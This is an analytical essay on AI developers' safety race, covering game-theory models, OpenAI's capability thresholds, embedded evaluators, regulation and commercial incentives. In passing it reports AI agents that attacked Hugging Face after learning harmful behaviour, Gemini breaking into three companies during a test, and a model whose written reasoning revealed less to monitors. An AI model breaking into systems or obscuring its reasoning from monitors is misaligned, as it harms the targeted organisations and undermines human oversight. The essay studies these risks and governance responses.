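If the second company waits, the first gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the second releases, the first gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. The first therefore does better by releasing in either case, and so does the second, so both release and get 1, although both would have preferred to wait and get 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, said that many safety researchers felt their companies were in this position. A company could stop and let less conscientious rivals take its place, or continue and risk contributing to enormous harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

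The companies can escape the dilemma if they expect to face it repeatedly. Suppose each waits until the other fails to wait, then never waits again. A company that doesn't wait gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If the chance of another round is always *q*, the expected total payoff is 3/(1 − *q*) for waiting and 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*) for not waiting. Waiting is the better choice if *q* is more than one-third.

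Cooperation works only if each company can see whether the other waited. It also fails if a company believes that whoever first automates AI research will win for good, because there may then be no later round in which rivals could punish it for going ahead. Belief in recursive self-improvement therefore makes cooperation harder at the point when Amodei thinks it is most necessary.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures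 enmity between the teams.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If two teams are half as hostile, both choose full safety. The risk also falls when skill matters more relative to haste (a larger *μ*).

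Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know how far ahead or behind they are. A team that knows it is slightly behind can cut its precautions just enough to overtake the leader, and a leader that knows this has to cut its own.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products year after year. It also assumes that caution always slows a team down, that no customer prefers the safer product, and that the teams can't make enforceable agreements. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and accepts it, so the model doesn't show commercial pressure making developers underestimate danger.

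### Three ways pressure could distort a decision

Critics who blame release schedules often combine three claims. A rival's launch might lead a developer to shorten its tests, as some employees said happened with GPT-4o. It might instead lead managers to read ambiguous test results too favourably. Or managers might estimate the danger accurately and launch anyway because they think waiting would be worse. Only the first two lead a company to underestimate risk, and each would leave different evidence.

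| Effect of pressure | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Shorter tests | Testers get less working time when a rival is about to launch, and tests continued after release find problems that would have changed the decision |
| Biased judgement | Staff rate the same results as less dangerous than reviewers with no stake in the launch do, or lower their estimates as the date approaches without new evidence |
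| Acceptance of a known risk | Internal estimates agree with outsiders' and with later incidents, but the company takes risks it would have refused without a close rival |

Developers could collect much of this evidence by recording a probability of serious harm before each launch. If a company gave each of 20 releases a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, it should expect one incident. If those estimates were right, four or more would happen only about 1.6% of the time, so that many would suggest the company had tested too little or judged the results too favourably. Outside reviewers could help tell which by estimating the risk from the same test results. If they also expected about one incident, the testing was probably inadequate.

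The public evidence about Anthropic fits the third claim best. When the company dropped its promise to pause, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The executive was openly arguing for accepting a risk. Anthropic warns investors about catastrophe and keeps building, so it almost certainly knows about the danger, though it may underestimate it. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call and that it may get this wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

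More time would help with shortened tests, and independent reviewers with biased judgement, but neither would stop a company from knowingly accepting a risk to other people. Preventing that requires changing what the company gains by going ahead. In the example above, if a regulator fined each company 2 for releasing early, waiting would become the better choice whatever the other company did.

### Shared thresholds

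OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, builds on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. It complains that it must make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

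It would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. An advantage is that companies could calculate it the same way on the same hidden text.

Perplexity is a poor predictor of particular dangers. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, which perplexity expresses in another form, but the model's bar exam score still jumped. Reinforcement learning can also change what a model does without making it better at predicting text, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired some of their worst behavior that way. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations too. For the first threshold, it would mainly assess whether people can still monitor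 the model, which is sensible because Astra's written reasoning revealed much less than that of earlier models.

OpenAI also published its own record of perplexity over time, although competitors could use it. Such openness makes everyone less careful in the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, but in the repeated game it makes cooperation possible because each company can check on the other. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the companies have an agreement to check, and so far they have none. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that OpenAI's proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

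### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, an arrangement modeled on bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he offered them desks, badges, company laptops, direct contact with staff and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. OpenAI made a matching promise the same day.

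Infobae objected that Anthropic had agreed to let others watch it but had not agreed to slow down. Watching would still help with the problem in the repeated game, because evaluators could check whether a company had kept its word. They could also detect biased judgement by comparing their own interpretation of a test with that of the company's staff.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given evaluators less access than it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds the arrangement costly and annoying.

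### Laws that could block training or release

Evaluators can report a dangerous decision but cannot stop it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed an American regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every sufficiently large model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block any model that failed. In November, Amodei extended the proposal to training and internal use. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, which a check before release would miss.

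Existing European and state laws require much less. They mostly oblige developers to assess risks before release and report serious incidents afterwards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

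Anthropic's goals in Congress are less clear than the essay suggests. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been privately promoting. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part about state law. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

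Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but doubts that required risk reports would have much effect, because a company could write one that satisfies the law but reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already has a compliance document for California separate from its own, more demanding policy.

### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic set the schedule, changed it and will decide when the work is good enough. It has similar control over the 14-day rule, since it decides what counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

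The prospectus is partial evidence of a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Embedded evaluators could provide much of the remaining evidence by confirming when training starts and publishing a log of what each new model did in its first 14 days. Neither step would reveal trade secrets.

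### Who would gain from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only the richest laboratories can afford would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out newcomers. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a quarter, for example, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue but 25% for a company with quarterly revenue of $200 million. Amodei would apply the law only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. But a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for testing just as its training costs were highest. Public funding for the tests would reduce this problem without weakening them.

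Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without saying how to control the officials who could switch it off. The June essay does address this by proposing to limit the government's power to four kinds of risk and calling for protection against political favouritism. Still, the concern is reasonable, given how little the government explained the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable that same month. An agency with published criteria and a right of appeal might have acted more predictably, though it could still have made a mistake.

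### Rivals and governments that keep going

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reports Google's claim that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

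Outsiders can't tell from release dates how much testing Google did, so its quick releases don't prove it was careless. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Whatever the quality of Google's tests, its pace puts Anthropic at a greater competitive disadvantage if it waits.

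Governments could change that, but the most important ones have refused so far. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies may be unable to agree on a pace without government help, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law, and Amodei has asked for an exemption.

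In reply to the argument about China, he says that American companies are usually 6 to 12 months ahead and that export controls on chips can help preserve the lead. In the first row of the table on waiting periods, a 90-day wait delays each new model by 30 days, so six models would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not wait as well. The United States would therefore have time to try the rule before it had to persuade China to wait too, but it could not keep the rule indefinitely on its own.

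### Whether caution pays

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if customers, employees or investors reward caution enough. If waiting brought a company an extra 1.5 from people who trusted it more, waiting alone would be worth 1.5 instead of 0, and waiting together would be worth 4.5 to each. Each company would then do better to wait, whatever the other did.

Amodei believes such rewards are strong. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Altman's immediate promise to admit evaluators is consistent with it. Anthropic also held a record share offering in the year it gave up part of its lead by keeping Mythos from general release.

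The stock market is weaker evidence. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the morning of the November essay, but Tech Trenches notes that some index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the six-week delay to do much damage. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to strong competition from Astra, so the slowdown doesn't prove that caution hurts sales.

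Some of Anthropic's choices clearly cost it money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways the company was helping to speed up the race, including $500 billion in computing deals. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, among them the Mythos delay, strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

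Caution is most likely to be profitable when it protects the customer, as with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against an engineered epidemic or a break-in at another company, because most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.
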